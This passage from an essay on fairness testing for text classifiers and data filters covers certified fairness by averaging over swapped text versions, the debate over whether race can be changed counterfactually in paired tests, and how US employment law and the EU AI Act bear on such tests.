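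To repair a classifier, their method runs it on a text and on the text's swapped versions, then combines the scores. The combined output is guaranteed to meet a formal condition they call $(\varepsilon, k)$-fairness. Garg and colleagues, for example, reported toxicity scores of 4% for "Some people are Christian", 28% for the "Jewish" version and 46% for the "Muslim" version. If each sentence instead received the plain average of all three scores, every version would score 26%, and no swap among them could change a filter's decision.

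The scores depend on the weights, though. According to Eaton and colleagues, Ma and colleagues gave the original text a weight of 0.1. If the other two sentences shared the remaining 0.9 equally, the new scores would be 34% for "Christian", 25% for "Jewish" and 19% for "Muslim". The range would shrink from 42 points to 15, but the order would reverse, and a filter with a limit of 30% would now reject only the sentence about Christians. With ten versions, a weight of 0.1 would be an equal share, and every version would get the same score.

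When the students applied the method to a sentiment classifier, it only slightly reduced violations in their test. Adding it to a classifier they had already repaired in two other ways increased violations from 16 to 26. One possible cause of the violations is that the software generates different variants from a swapped sentence than from the original, so the two averages don't match. A single course project is weak evidence against the method, and the students may have implemented it differently, but the result is still a reason to test a certified filter.

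Ma and colleagues describe the overhead of their guarantee as modest. For a data filter, averaging over ten versions of each page means running the classifier ten times per page, which may be practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model grading billions of pages. Averaging also mishandles asymmetric pairs, just as training on swapped pairs does. The guarantee is also only as sensible as the substitutions it covers, and one of Ma and colleagues' examples pairs "Christianity" with "Islamism", which usually means a political ideology rather than the religion of Islam.

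Some certificates are themselves only probable. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) describes a method that certifies one input at a time. It represents the input as a list of numbers, moves that list a limited distance in the direction associated with a group attribute, and checks that the decision stays the same throughout. The guarantee holds with probability at least

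$$1-\alpha_{cs}-\alpha_{rs}$$

where the two $\alpha$ values are the error rates allowed in the two steps of the calculation. If both were 1%, each certificate would be at least 98% reliable. For a billion certified documents, that would still allow 20 million mistakes, more than the 3 million that a clean test on 1,000 pairs leaves possible. The error rates would have to be far smaller for a web-scale filter.

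### Can a tester change race and nothing else?

Name swaps follow the design of a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Many researchers interpret such results as the effect of race alone, but Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that there is no such effect to measure.

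She starts from the view that race is a social position rather than a physical trait like freckles. Slavery, segregation and immigration law gave racial categories their meaning, and those meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a person. If a Black applicant and a white applicant both list a high school diploma, an employer who knows that segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools may value the two diplomas differently. The employer then doesn't see two candidates who differ only in race, even though their qualifications match on paper.

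The researcher could name a particular school or add a test score to make the diplomas seem equal. But choosing that correction requires knowing how race affects schooling and judging what a fair employer should ignore. Kohler-Hausmann compares looking for the effect of race alone to removing a country's history, language and institutions, then asking how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects it.

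She thinks paired experiments can still be useful. In her view, the résumé study is good evidence of discrimination because most people agree that applicants with those résumés deserve the same response. This moral judgement, rather than the experimental design that researchers usually credit, makes the result evidence of discrimination.

The same judgement can also lead people to accept a difference in treatment. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, an expert for the plaintiffs calculated that an Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had a chance above 95% if treated as African American. Kohler-Hausmann points out that people can accept such a figure and still disagree about whether the policy was discriminatory. Similarly, a data filter designed to accept more text in an underrepresented dialect would fail an invariance test.

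One reply, from the statisticians Greiner and Rubin, is to measure the effect of a decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Kohler-Hausmann answers that the problem remains, because the race an employer perceives still changes what the diploma means to them.

Weinberger's (2023) reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* fits data filters better because it doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions. Weinberger treats a name as a signal that normally varies with race. The experimenter changes it to what it would probably have been if the applicant's race had been different, and observes the outcome. Weinberger borrows Kohler-Hausmann's imaginary society, in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Giving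 a commoner a cape wouldn't explain why Royals have privileges, but it would be a good test of whether people on that street treat Royals differently.

The test works only if the swapped names or phrases reliably signal the intended group to the filter. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome because the people they surveyed didn't associate them with Black men, even though the names were disproportionately common among African Americans. For a filter, the relevant associations are those in the data it was trained on. A name that every American reader would recognise as Black could be too rare in that data for the filter to have learned anything from it, and a pass with that name would be almost meaningless. The tester should therefore check that the names or phrases appear in the filter's training data often enough, and in suitable contexts.

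Weinberger also limits the account to cases where somebody or something detects a person's race. It doesn't cover decisions based on indirect proxies, such as refusing loans to everyone in certain neighbourhoods. A filter that rejects most forum posts is a similar case.

A year later, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agreed that researchers can test for discrimination, but argued that every test depends on a view of what race is and what treatment is fair. They give the example of researchers who hold criminal record and income constant when estimating the effect of race on prosecutors' decisions. Those researchers may believe that perceiving someone's race brings no assumptions about crime or money, which is a factual claim that somebody could check. Otherwise, they believe that it does bring such assumptions but that these shouldn't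 count, which is a moral choice.

Filter tests involve the same kind of choice. If testers keep an African American English version of a page shorter than the original instead of padding it, they treat leaving out words as part of the dialect. Statistics can't confirm that view because it depends on how the testers define dialect.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to describe race as a cause while accepting that it is socially constructed. They compare race to a general colour such as red. If a bird pecks at anything red, it pecks at a crimson ball both because the ball is red and because it is crimson. "Red" is a useful summary because every shade of red has the same effect. In their model, race similarly summarises more specific features, such as names, education and social relations, and it causes an outcome if changing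 race by changing those features changes the outcome.

Mossé and colleagues allow a summary such as "the effect of race" to be approximate, provided that the average effect of the specific features is close to nearly all of their individual effects. Suppose a tester finds that changing names lowers a filter's pass rate by 1 point, changing identity terms lowers it by 2, and changing dialect lowers it by 15. The average is 6 points, which isn't close to any of the three, so the tester should report each effect separately. If the effects were 5, 6 and 7 points, the summary would be much more reasonable.

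Kohler-Hausmann's objection is convincing against a developer who claims that a filter "ignores race" because it passed a name-swap test. It is much weaker against a narrow claim like Garg and colleagues', which is only about words in a text. Testers can make that narrow claim without a theory of race, but they need one to choose the names and to explain why the result matters.

### Does the law require these tests?

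US employment law has a test very close to a swap test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employers from taking certain actions because of a person's sex or race. In a 2020 decision that Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court described its test of causation as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But Title VII covers how employers treat workers, not how developers choose web pages.

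The cases behind that decision also show that "one thing" can be ambiguous. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If only the employee's sex changes, she is a woman married to a man and keeps her job. If the marriage must also stay same-sex, she is a woman married to a woman and is still fired. Weinberger uses this example to show that choosing between the two comparisons requires social and moral judgement. The Court chose the first comparison and ruled for the employees.

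A tester who changes the author of the blog post about moving house from a woman to a man has the same choice. Keeping "my wife" turns the same-sex couple into a man and a woman, while changing it to "my husband" keeps the couple same-sex. A filter that penalises same-sex couples could change its decision on the first swap but not the second, so the tester should report both results.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating training data. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. An audit, a paired test or both could help meet these requirements, since the article doesn't prescribe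 a method.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 10 doesn't apply to a general-purpose language model just because someone might later build a hiring tool with it. Developers of such models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Their technical documentation must describe how they cleaned and filtered the training data and, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases. The Act exempts some openly released models from this requirement. A developer could meet the requirement by describing an audit of pass rates, without running a swap test.
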